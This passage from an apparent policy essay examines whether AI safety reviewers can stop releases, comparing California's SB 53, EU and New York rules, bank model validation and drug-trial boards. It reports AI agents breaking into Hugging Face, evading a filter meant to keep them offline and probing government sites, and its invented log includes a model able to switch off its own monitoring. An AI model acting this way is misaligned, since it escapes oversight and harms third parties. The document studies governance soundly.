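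A hold that only the board can lift is possible but difficult to override. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, "contingent delegation", in which a subordinate acts freely and the boss can step in later, but doing so is difficult enough that the boss does it only when a lot is at stake. With a hold, executives would have to decide whether a launch is worth an argument in front of the directors.

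A board that is more independent than the chief executive but understands the models less well might override 5% of correct objections and 50% of mistaken ones. The invented company would then release 1.2 unsafe models and hold 4.75 safe ones. This is better than leaving the decision to well-informed leaders if an unsafe release does more than 9.5 times as much harm as a delay, and better than a veto if it does less than about 24 times as much. These figures ignore the time models spend waiting for the board, which could be long if the directors meet only every three months.

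In theory, requiring written reasons is better than the hold because it allows as few unsafe releases and causes fewer needless delays. But it works only if the chief executive would be embarrassed to give a weak reason. If commercial pressure outweighs that embarrassment, the hold is worth the extra delays because the board is independent.

A company could also have to notify a regulator whenever it overrides its reviewers. Notice before the launch would give the regulator time to ask questions, while notice afterwards would mainly help assign blame. Either could make reviewers less candid. If every formal objection could lead to a call from the regulator, managers would prefer to hear doubts in conversation, and a reviewer who wants to stay on good terms with them might raise them only that way. Sending the regulator every recommendation, favourable or not, would make a single objection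 less conspicuous.

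## What makes a power to block enforceable

Suppose the safety reviewer in the biological weapons example places a hold on Monday's launch, and the chief executive launches anyway. The reviewer can complain to the board, which can order the company to withdraw the model. If the directors do nothing, only someone outside the company can enforce the hold. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could invoke their agreements on the Safety and Security Committee. Elsewhere, a reviewer would have to rely mainly on the new laws on frontier AI, none of which requires a developer to let anyone on its staff or board stop a release.

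### California penalises broken promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

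The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. The two that bear on the power to stop a model are its internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively itself. A company could probably cover both by explaining that the chief executive reads a report and then decides. The law does not require a reviewer who is independent of the developers or who can stop a model.

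If a company breaks its own framework, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. If each delay costs the company $50 million, paying one such penalty to launch on time would be much cheaper. The law does not specify how to count violations, so the state might argue that each day of a forbidden release is a separate one. Bad publicity could also cost more than the penalty. But the penalty clause does not provide for a court order taking the model off the market.

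The state also has to find out that a breach took place. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticized the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more favorable. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own practices and government bodies check their claims, though it also recommends that California strengthen its capacity for such checks. The state does receive regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, as well as reports of serious incidents, but neither would normally reveal that a chief executive had ignored a hold.

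### What an overruled reviewer can tell the state

SB 53 may help reviewers more through its whistleblower rules than through its penalties. The rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most safety reviewers. The law bars developers from punishing these employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

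Unlike OpenAI's own reporting procedure, the law does not require the employee to allege that the company broke a rule. Before Monday, the tester in the example could tell the attorney general about the attack on the model's refusals. The law's examples of catastrophic risk include a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, if more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured. However, the law does not require the attorney general to respond by Monday, and it does not authorize the attorney general to suspend the launch while investigating.

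If the company then dismissed the tester, the tester could sue. Once the tester had shown that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court could also grant temporary relief while the case continued. These measures protect the tester's job, but the model would stay on sale.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for the same kinds of concern and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them. The channel partly fills a gap in OpenAI's own rules, which do not require the chief executive to tell the board about an override. A tester who used it could expect the directors to hear of the danger within about three months, which may be too late to stop a launch but still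 leaves time to withdraw the model.

### What Europe and New York add

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about who does what. Companies choose whether to sign it, and signing gives them a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter divides responsibility for severe risks into four roles:

- Executives who run the business own the risks it creates.
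- At least one other executive, who must not be in charge of the research or products that create the risk, supports and monitors them.
- An internal auditor or similar person gives assurance that the process is adequate, with outside assurance where appropriate.
- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees the whole arrangement.

This closely resembles the three lines of defence at banks, with a board above them. Under the chapter, companies should also let staff challenge decisions about severe risks and give the people who assess those risks enough independence to be unbiased.

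A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to take further measures, such as keeping the model off the market. But the company makes that judgment itself, and the chapter does not give the monitoring executive the power to refuse a release. A chief executive could sign the code, appoint a well-qualified risk officer and still overrule that officer.

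The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, enough to outweigh the cost of a delay. The European Union can therefore block a model from outside the company, but only within its own market. If a signatory's framework included a hold and its chief executive ignored it, the AI Office could treat that as evidence that the company was not managing its risks as the Act requires.

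The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The final law, which applies from 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

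Even the abandoned ban would not have created an internal veto, because it restricted the company as a whole. But an overruled reviewer could have cited it as a rule the company had not written.

| Law | Must someone inside be able to stop a release? | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| EU Code of Practice, backed by the AI Act | No, but the company must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
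| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, so compulsory transparency is the right place to start. That is a fair objection to laws that prescribe particular tests, but it seems weaker against a law that requires a company to name someone who can hold a release, since banks have had model approvers through several generations of models.

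### The incentive to leave a veto out

Under SB 53, a company can be penalized for breaking its own published safety framework, which gives companies a reason to commit to less. For example, one developer's framework might let the head of safety refuse any release unless the board lifts the refusal, while another's might only require the chief executive to consider the head of safety's advice. If both chief executives consider the same objection and launch the same dangerous model anyway, only the first company has broken its framework and can be penalized for doing so.

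A lawyer advising the first company would probably suggest changing "can refuse" to "can recommend", or moving the rule into an internal policy. After either change, the head of safety might keep the same power in practice, but nobody outside the company could enforce it.

The incentive to leave a veto out of a published framework is limited. A $1 million penalty deters a company drafting its framework no more than it deters one about to launch. A company may also want a published veto because it reassures customers, recruits or regulators. Under SB 53, the company can remove the veto later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Still, a company that publishes a veto takes on a legal risk for benefits it could mostly get from an unpublished rule. If the law required every large developer to have such a power, leaving it out would also be a violation, and this incentive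 would largely disappear.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

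Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework and therefore the law. The framework calls for extra safeguards at the High level for cybersecurity, to prevent a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

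OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect measures.

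Nathan Calvin of Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch. The system card offers some support for the critics, since it reports "improved long-horizon autonomy" in hacking exercises, but an improvement does not prove that the model had reached the level OpenAI had in mind.

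The reviewers had supported this launch, so the case doesn't show what happens when a company ignores them. OpenAI cited their judgement in its defence. An advisory group's support for a launch can therefore protect a company legally, even though the group has no power to stop one.

The system card also shows how much discretion a loosely worded rule leaves. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for ways around the program that screens hacking-related requests and the model's answers. They found six attacks that worked on every test request. OpenAI judged these "not blocking", citing the nature of the attacks and its other safeguards, and planned to fix them. Since the Preparedness Framework only requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, launching with known vulnerabilities did not clearly breach it. A rule against launching while such an attack still worked would have been far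 easier to enforce, and OpenAI would have had to postpone the release.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over the model appears to have followed.

### OpenAI's separate legal framework

The Midas Project had treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. Less than four months later, OpenAI designated a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its SB 53 framework. The new document has no rule linking a High cybersecurity rating to safeguards against deception and sabotage, so the same complaint would be much harder to make today.

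Not For Private Gain called the new document "watered-down" and listed what it leaves out, including the halt to development at the Critical level and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. The legal framework also covers fewer of the models that only staff use.

The rule on Critical models came up in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved appeared to have met the Critical standard for cybersecurity, and asked whether OpenAI planned to have the matching safeguards before going further. If only the legal framework counts under SB 53, California could not have penalised OpenAI for breaking that rule even if Calvin was right.

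The state could argue that the Preparedness Framework's appendix on decision-making is also binding because the legal framework refers to it, especially since SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's internal governance. OpenAI could answer that it has named one document as its legal framework and that the appendix is background. Even if the state won, the ruling might not help a reviewer much, because the appendix leaves the decision to the chief executive.

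This fits the drafting incentive, but it does not prove that OpenAI acted on it. The company gives another reason for keeping two documents, saying that its own approach may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and goes beyond legal requirements in places. One document for California and Europe is also simpler to maintain. And the legal framework still bars deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. To enforce that rule, the state would need to show that OpenAI did not honestly consider the risk acceptable. A memo in which the Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards inadequate would be useful evidence, although the chief executive could claim to have disagreed in good faith.

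SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, promised that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). If OpenAI did not intend to follow that framework, the promise itself could be a violation. The law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so a sincere promise that the company later abandons would probably not violate it.

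### California's lawsuit under older laws

When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, it relied on laws older and broader than SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, and mentions none under SB 53.

SB 53's definitions may explain this. Most incidents a developer must report involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An attack that copied a company's data and hurt nobody does not fit easily into any of these categories. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that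 OpenAI wanted a stronger law. Lehane later described one change OpenAI had sought in California, a duty to notify any organisation whose protected systems a model breaks into during development or testing.

Under the older laws, the state has asked the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them, remedies that SB 53's penalty clause does not offer. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. If the state wins, a judge could impose conditions on how OpenAI tests its models, and executives would risk far more by ignoring those conditions than by ignoring an internal safety reviewer. Lawsuits are slow, though, and the state filed this one four months after the attack.

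The amount could again be small. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so incidents in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the two defendants would owe a total of about $400,000. Counting every customer whom OpenAI allegedly misled would produce a much larger sum.

According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 such incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is accurate, it supports ARI's criticism that a law based on disclosure needs a way to check what companies disclose. The attorney general had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. Investigators can also subpoena a reviewer's rejected memo, so an objection is worth putting in writing even when the chief executive is certain to dismiss it.

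### Proposals for an outside veto

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would apply regardless of what companies promise. It would require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier developers, with evaluators working inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

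For the company, a government block would be a binding veto. It would apply to training, so it could also cover research models that a company never plans to release. The evaluators matter as much as the veto, because officials who learned about a model only from its developer would have to rely on the same reports that OpenAI's chief executive can now accept or reject, and might receive them later.

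David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the bending of regulation to an industry's own advantage, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic could afford a team to deal with resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor could. If the government later blocked a rival's training run, Anthropic would keep its lead without building a better model. The leaders of the other large developers had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which may look like agreement on the danger or like incumbents acting on a common interest.

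The objection is weaker if the rules cover only the largest companies. SB 53 already exempts developers with $500 million or less in revenue from its full duties, and Lehane wants federal safety rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Those laboratories would bear the costs, and a start-up could grow for years before it had to be evaluated. Amodei's plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training, which is an odd thing to seek purely for commercial advantage, though a company can sincerely want a rule and also profit from it.

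Capture can also happen through hiring. Few people understand these models well enough to judge them, and many of those people work for the developers or soon will. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has moved to Anthropic, one adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives reports of AI incidents. An official who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to block its training run. Legislators could reduce this risk by making evaluators wait a year or two before joining a company they have assessed, but this would further shrink the small group of candidates.

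## Whether advisory review can count as effective challenge

No current law on frontier AI requires a developer to let a reviewer stop a release, so most reviewers will probably continue only to advise. Whether advice can meet the banking standard of effective challenge depends largely on what "influence" means in that standard.

### Two readings of influence

In the FDIC's version of the 2011 guidance, influence comes from "a combination of" explicit authority, standing in the organisation and the support of senior managers. On a strict reading, a reviewer needs all three, so a safety reviewer whom the chief executive admires but who has no formal authority fails the standard. Formal authority matters because the other two depend on goodwill, which a reviewer may lose over the launch the company cares about most.

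How much authority reviewers need under the strict reading is less clear. The 2011 guidance gave validators only the authority to challenge and escalate, so under a lenient version, reviewers would only need to be able to take a dispute above the decision-maker. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group seems to fall short of even that, because the company's framework gives it no right to go to the board. Anthropic's testers come closer, since their feedback on a Risk Report reaches the directors. A severe version would require someone on the review side who can stop a model's release, and at Anthropic only the Responsible Scaling Officer might qualify.

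The functional reading relies on a later passage about the managers to whom validators report. These managers can demonstrate their influence by "a pattern of actual instances" in which the bank appropriately changed a model, or its use, as a result of validation. Suppose a bank's validators can only write memos, but the lending department fixes nine of every ten faults they report. On this reading, the bank could show that its validators have influence even though they cannot block anything.

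The 2026 replacement supports the functional reading, because the Federal Reserve and the other agencies dropped explicit authority from their account of influence. British practice also supports it, because validators there only make recommendations, yet their regulator still expects them to provide effective challenge.

A record of past changes is evidence of reviewers' influence, but it can mislead. Reviewers may have won several small arguments and never had a large one. Some changes may not have resulted from the review, because the developer might have fixed the fault anyway. And a company that has built only a few dangerous models has hardly any cases from which to establish a pattern.

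The functional reading depends on the factual claim that people who can only advise can regularly change what a powerful organisation does. Researchers have measured something close to this in drug regulation.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine. In difficult cases, it can consult an advisory committee, mostly doctors, statisticians and other experts from outside the agency. The committee hears from the company and FDA staff, usually in public, and votes on questions that the agency has written. The FDA may then decide against the committee's vote.

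Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in the *Milbank Quarterly*, compared the recommendations of FDA advisory committees from 2008 to 2015 with the agency's later decisions. The FDA disagreed with 22% of the recommendations. In about three quarters of those disagreements it was more restrictive than its advisers, for example by refusing a product they had supported. Out of every 100 recommendations, it was therefore stricter than the advice on roughly 16 or 17 and more permissive on only 5 or 6.

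A newer count found a higher rate of agreement but a less reassuring pattern of disagreement. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Health Forum*, studied 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88% of 298 votes. The agency approved new drugs 97% of the time when a committee supported approval, but withheld approval only 67% of the time when a committee opposed it.

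The two studies overlap in years but cover different sets of questions, which may explain part of the difference. Timing could explain more of it. If the FDA refuses a drug in 2012 and approves it in 2015 because of a new trial, a researcher who looks only at the first decision will count the drug differently from one who looks at the last.

For safety reviewers, the votes against approval are the relevant ones, because companies seldom have to be forced to follow a recommendation to launch. A company following the FDA's pattern would launch about a third of the models its reviewers opposed. As in the earlier calculation with error rates, that could be good or bad, depending on whether leaders override the mistaken objections or the correct ones.

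Agreement also doesn't show that the committee influenced the FDA, because both read much the same evidence and would often agree even if the FDA never looked at the vote. FDA staff brief the members and choose the questions, which gives the agency some influence over the advice. A better test would compare the decision the FDA intended to make before the meeting with the one it made afterward, but neither study had data on the intended decision.

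The FDA also generally decides whether to consult a committee. Daval and colleagues found that the number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An agency that stopped consulting committees on drugs it had already decided to approve could raise its rate of agreement with them without giving their advice any more weight.

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is the best-known case of the FDA rejecting its advisers' view. In November 2020 the committee considered whether one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, given that another trial was unfavourable. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June for a different reason, that it reduced deposits of a protein in the brain. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who co-wrote the 2023 count.

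The vote did not stop the approval, but it made the override obvious the day it happened, and everyone could compare the agency's reasons with the committee's. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and the manufacturer later withdrew it from sale. If the same ten experts had sent a private memo, outsiders might not have known anyone had objected.

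### Why drug companies obey the boards that monitor their trials

Unlike an AI developer, the FDA does not sell the products it reviews, so a closer comparison is the data monitoring board of a clinical trial, a small group of outside experts who look at the results while the trial is running. The board can recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial, but the sponsor, typically the company that hopes to sell the drug, formally decides.

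In late 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug meant to raise "good" cholesterol, in about 15,000 patients. It had spent roughly $800 million on the drug. On 2 December the trial's board reported that 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group, and recommended stopping the trial. The board had no power to compel Pfizer to act, but Pfizer stopped the trial that day and abandoned the drug.

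Sponsors usually follow such advice, though there seems to be no count comparable to those for the FDA. One reason is that sponsors normally have little basis for disputing it. To protect the trial from bias, only the board and the statisticians who serve it see the results broken down by group, so a chief executive who wants to continue can't argue from the data that the deaths look like chance. The board and the sponsor also agree in advance, in a written charter, on how the board will work and often on how strong the evidence must be before it recommends stopping. Where they have set such a threshold, a sponsor that rejected the recommendation would have to dispute a rule it accepted before anyone knew the results.

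Continuing the trial would also be dangerous for the company. Doctors would be giving patients a drug that independent experts had judged harmful, and the ethics committees that approved the trial could withdraw approval. The company would eventually have to show the results to a regulator. Under *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), an international guideline that the FDA uses, monitoring boards should keep records of all their meetings, including the interim results, and make them available for review after the trial. Pfizer could have rejected the advice, but it could not have expected to keep the advice or the deaths secret.

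A board can also take its concerns outside the company. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring board wrote to the company and to US health officials that the figure might rest on outdated data. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, one of the agencies notified, published the concern within a day. Two days later AstraZeneca issued an updated figure of 76%. The difference was small, but the company probably corrected it so quickly in large part because the officials had received the same letter.

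### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

Publicity, recorded votes, outside members and a regulator who sees the same file all help give this kind of advice force, but the drug cases suggest that they aren't equally important. Sponsors follow monitoring boards' advice even though the boards meet in private, so advice need not be public when it is given if someone with power will read it later. A recorded vote mainly prevents a decision-maker from describing a ten-to-nothing defeat as a range of views. Outside members are freer to object because their careers don't depend on the sponsor, although the sponsor may pay them for the work.

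The regulator is probably the hardest to replace. AstraZeneca and Pfizer both needed approval from officials who would learn what the advisers had found. A chief executive can launch an AI model in the United States without such approval, and may never have to show anyone the reviewers' advice.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group meets few of these conditions, because it consists of company leaders, its chair can make decisions on its behalf, and neither the public nor a regulator routinely sees its advice. Unlike the chief executive of a drug company, OpenAI's chief executive can see all the evidence and can always find some part of it that favours going ahead.

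Anthropic does somewhat better, because its directors, trustees, many employees and some outside reviewers see its Risk Reports. But the outside reviewers comment only after the company's leaders have approved a report, whereas a clinical trial's monitoring board gives its advice while the sponsor can still stop the trial.

The four outside groups that began assessing OpenAI from within in November 2026 could supply what the advisory group lacks. OpenAI's protocols for them cover disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, which all have parallels in the rules for drug advisers. The assessors would be more like a trial's board if the company had to wait for their opinion before launching, and if a regulator received that opinion at the same time.

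So the evidence from medicine supports part of the functional reading. Advice without a veto can stop an $800 million project, but the adviser in that case had independent standing, better information than the decision-maker and a reader in government. The case does not show that a memo to a chief executive would work equally well.

### Who began the delays of 2026

AI developers stopped or postponed work several times in 2026. Under the functional view, these delays count as the required pattern only if reviewers caused them. OpenAI and Anthropic seldom say publicly who first asked for a delay.

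| Delay | What prompted it | Who explained it in public | Reviewer known to have asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: some training, for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level | The company and its chief scientist | None named |
| OpenAI, September: training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent reached the live internet | The company | None named |
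| Anthropic, announced 30 November: pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to the chief executive | The chief executive | None named |
| OpenAI, dates unknown: two models | Not disclosed | The board committee's chair, under oath | The Safety and Security Committee |

The committee's two requests, which Zico Kolter described in court, are the only entries that a reviewing body is known to have begun.

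The August case is the most promising of the other three. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. If the Safety Advisory Group concluded that Astra might have reached that level, its finding could have led to the pause without anyone having to object. The group would then have had real influence through a rule that leaders had accepted in advance, much as a trial's monitoring board does through its charter. But OpenAI has not said who made the finding or whether any executive resisted it.

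There are other explanations for August. OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face and four other services, and leading safety experts had signed a public letter calling for slower development. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. Andrew Freedman, head of the safety nonprofit Fathom, considered it a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He also pointed to how the company's researchers might react without a pause. If he was right, staff had some influence that the frameworks don't describe.

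In September an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause the rest. This looks like a good use of safety documents, because work stopped after a written assumption turned out to be false. OpenAI again identified the decision-maker only as "we".

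It is also unclear how quickly OpenAI widened the stop. The incident happened on Sunday 20 September, and the company later dated its pause from that day. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, placed the decision on the following Friday, hours after the company disclosed other incidents involving federal websites. If reviewers asked for a general pause on Sunday, getting it that evening would show that they had a great deal of influence, while getting it on Friday, when the press was already calling, would show that they had less.

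Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident, so public embarrassment explains less of it. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been calling for a slowdown since September, which is enough to explain why he ordered one. Nothing he announced indicates whether the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for the delay, supported it or thought it too short.

A pause chosen by executives shows their caution, but it is weak evidence that their reviewers have influence. As a rough calculation, suppose that after a public break-in, a company with influential reviewers would pause 95 times in 100, and a company that ignores its reviewers would pause 85 times in 100. Seeing the pause should then multiply the odds that the reviewers are influential by only 95/85, or about 1.1. A refusal to launch a profitable model that no outsider had complained about would be much stronger evidence, because a company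 that ignores its reviewers would rarely do that.

A change from August gives staff more than an advisory role. Forlini reported that when OpenAI's new monitoring system raises an alarm, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, they must pause the training run or evaluation immediately. Unresolved doubt therefore stops the work, whereas OpenAI's release rules allow the chief executive to proceed despite it. Even a strict reader might accept this as explicit authority, at least over a single run. The authority does not extend to releases, and the public description leaves out who can order a restart.

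### David Robinson's resignation

The strongest public evidence against the influence of OpenAI's reviewers came on 3 October, two days after the September pause ended, when David Robinson published an essay in *The Atlantic* explaining why he had resigned after three and a half years. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted the kind of rigour found at nuclear plants.

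Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases models, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes these passages from TechCrunch's report. A week later he repeated to NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

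OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It could also point to the pause that had just ended and to a model release it had delayed over safety concerns. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), a brief AI-assisted item, mentioned the delay. OpenAI had defended iterative deployment in July, after failures of its long-running model led it to build new tests. On that view, developers can discover some of what to test for only through failures, and they should have those failures early and on a small scale.

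The reply and the criticism can both be true, because a company may add safeguards every month and still launch too quickly for reviewers to examine each model properly. Robinson's complaint also concerns reviewers' incentives and time, as well as their influence. The 2011 bank guidance lists corporate culture as one source of reviewers' incentive to challenge a model. A reviewer who has to finish one launch report before the next model arrives also has less time for the work, however competent they are.

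Robinson's account is limited as evidence. In the published extracts, he does not describe a launch that went ahead over a reviewer's objection. He led the writing of reports, which is different from deciding what the Safety Advisory Group recommends. People who resign in protest are also more critical than those who stay, though they may be freer to speak. Bot Mutiny noted that OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's departure, but the dismissals may have made the remaining staff warier of discussing their disagreements outside the company.

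Still, he worked on 12 launches, so he is unusually well placed to judge whether reviews changed anything, and he left thinking the company was not careful enough. His view should count for more than OpenAI's general statement that it keeps improving, but a list of what reviewers asked for before each launch and what they got would be better evidence.

### A log that would settle the question

Such a list for one developer would need to record the objections reviewers raised, the changes that followed, any overrides and the reasons for them, and how long each dispute took. Banks already keep similar records. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance mentions documentation that helps a bank track "recommendations, responses, and exceptions". OpenAI has committed to documenting its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, so it should already have some of this material.

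The log also needs to record what the launch team planned before the objection, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the review changed the plan. Reviewers should enter an objection when they first raise it. If they wait for a formal meeting, a manager may talk them out of it beforehand, leaving no record of the objection.

Here is one invented developer's log for a year.

| Raised | Objection and request | Plan beforehand | What happened | Days to resolve |
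|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Model A: a new wording gets past the biology refusals. Fix it before launch. | Launch on 9 March | Engineers fixed it; launch on 18 March | 12 |
| 5 March | Model A: monitoring takes two days to flag an attacker. Cut this to an hour. | No change | Chief executive overrode; reason given: few novices would keep trying | 2 |
| 14 May | Model B: test logs are incomplete. Repeat the tests. | Repeat already scheduled | Testers repeated them | 4 |
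| 2 June | Model B: it can switch off its own monitoring. Keep staff from using it. | Open it to all staff | 40 staff had access until engineers fixed it | 11 |
| 8 September | Model C, the flagship: refusals fail in long conversations. Postpone the launch. | Launch on 10 September | Chief executive overrode; no reason given; launch on 10 September | 2 |
| 9 September | Model C: screening misses two languages. Fix it before launch. | Launch on 10 September | Launch on 10 September; still open on 31 December | More than 113 |

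The review changed the plan in only two of the six cases, because the testers had already scheduled the repeat in May. A company spokesperson could still truthfully report that changes followed half of the objections. The June change was a compromise, since the reviewers had wanted no staff to use the model.

Six cases are too few for a reliable percentage. If each objection had the same independent chance of changing the plan, two successes in six would give a 95% confidence interval for that chance of about 4% to 78%. Looking at what each change required of the developer is more useful. These reviewers obtained a nine-day delay for Model A and a restriction on staff use of Model B, but nothing for the flagship.

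The log contains two overrides, but the objection about languages had the same effect as a third. Although nobody rejected it, the company launched the model while the request was open and then left it open, much as JPMorgan never automated the spreadsheets its reviewers had complained about. A reader should therefore compare the date of each resolution with the launch date, because a 12-day dispute is a success for the reviewer only if the launch waits.

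The two overrides deserve different treatment because the chief executive gave a reason the company can check in March but not in September. The company can check the March claim by counting how many users kept trying after a refusal. If hardly any did, the override was probably reasonable, and the reviewers may have asked for too much. If 300 did in the first month, the chief executive's next prediction deserves less trust.

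The gap in the log between June and September needs explaining too. Perhaps nobody tested a new model that summer, or perhaps the reviewers found faults and saw no point in reporting them. An auditor could compare the log with the test results from those months and ask about any serious failure that the reviewers didn't object to.

A strict reader would fail this developer without reading the log, because the chief executive can override everyone. A functional reader would give the reviewers some credit for the spring but would also fail the developer, because the reviewers' influence disappeared when the launch was important. The September entry could have changed the functional reader's verdict. If the chief executive had planned to launch on the 10th but waited until October for the repair after reading the objection, that entry would be better evidence of influence than the other five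 together.
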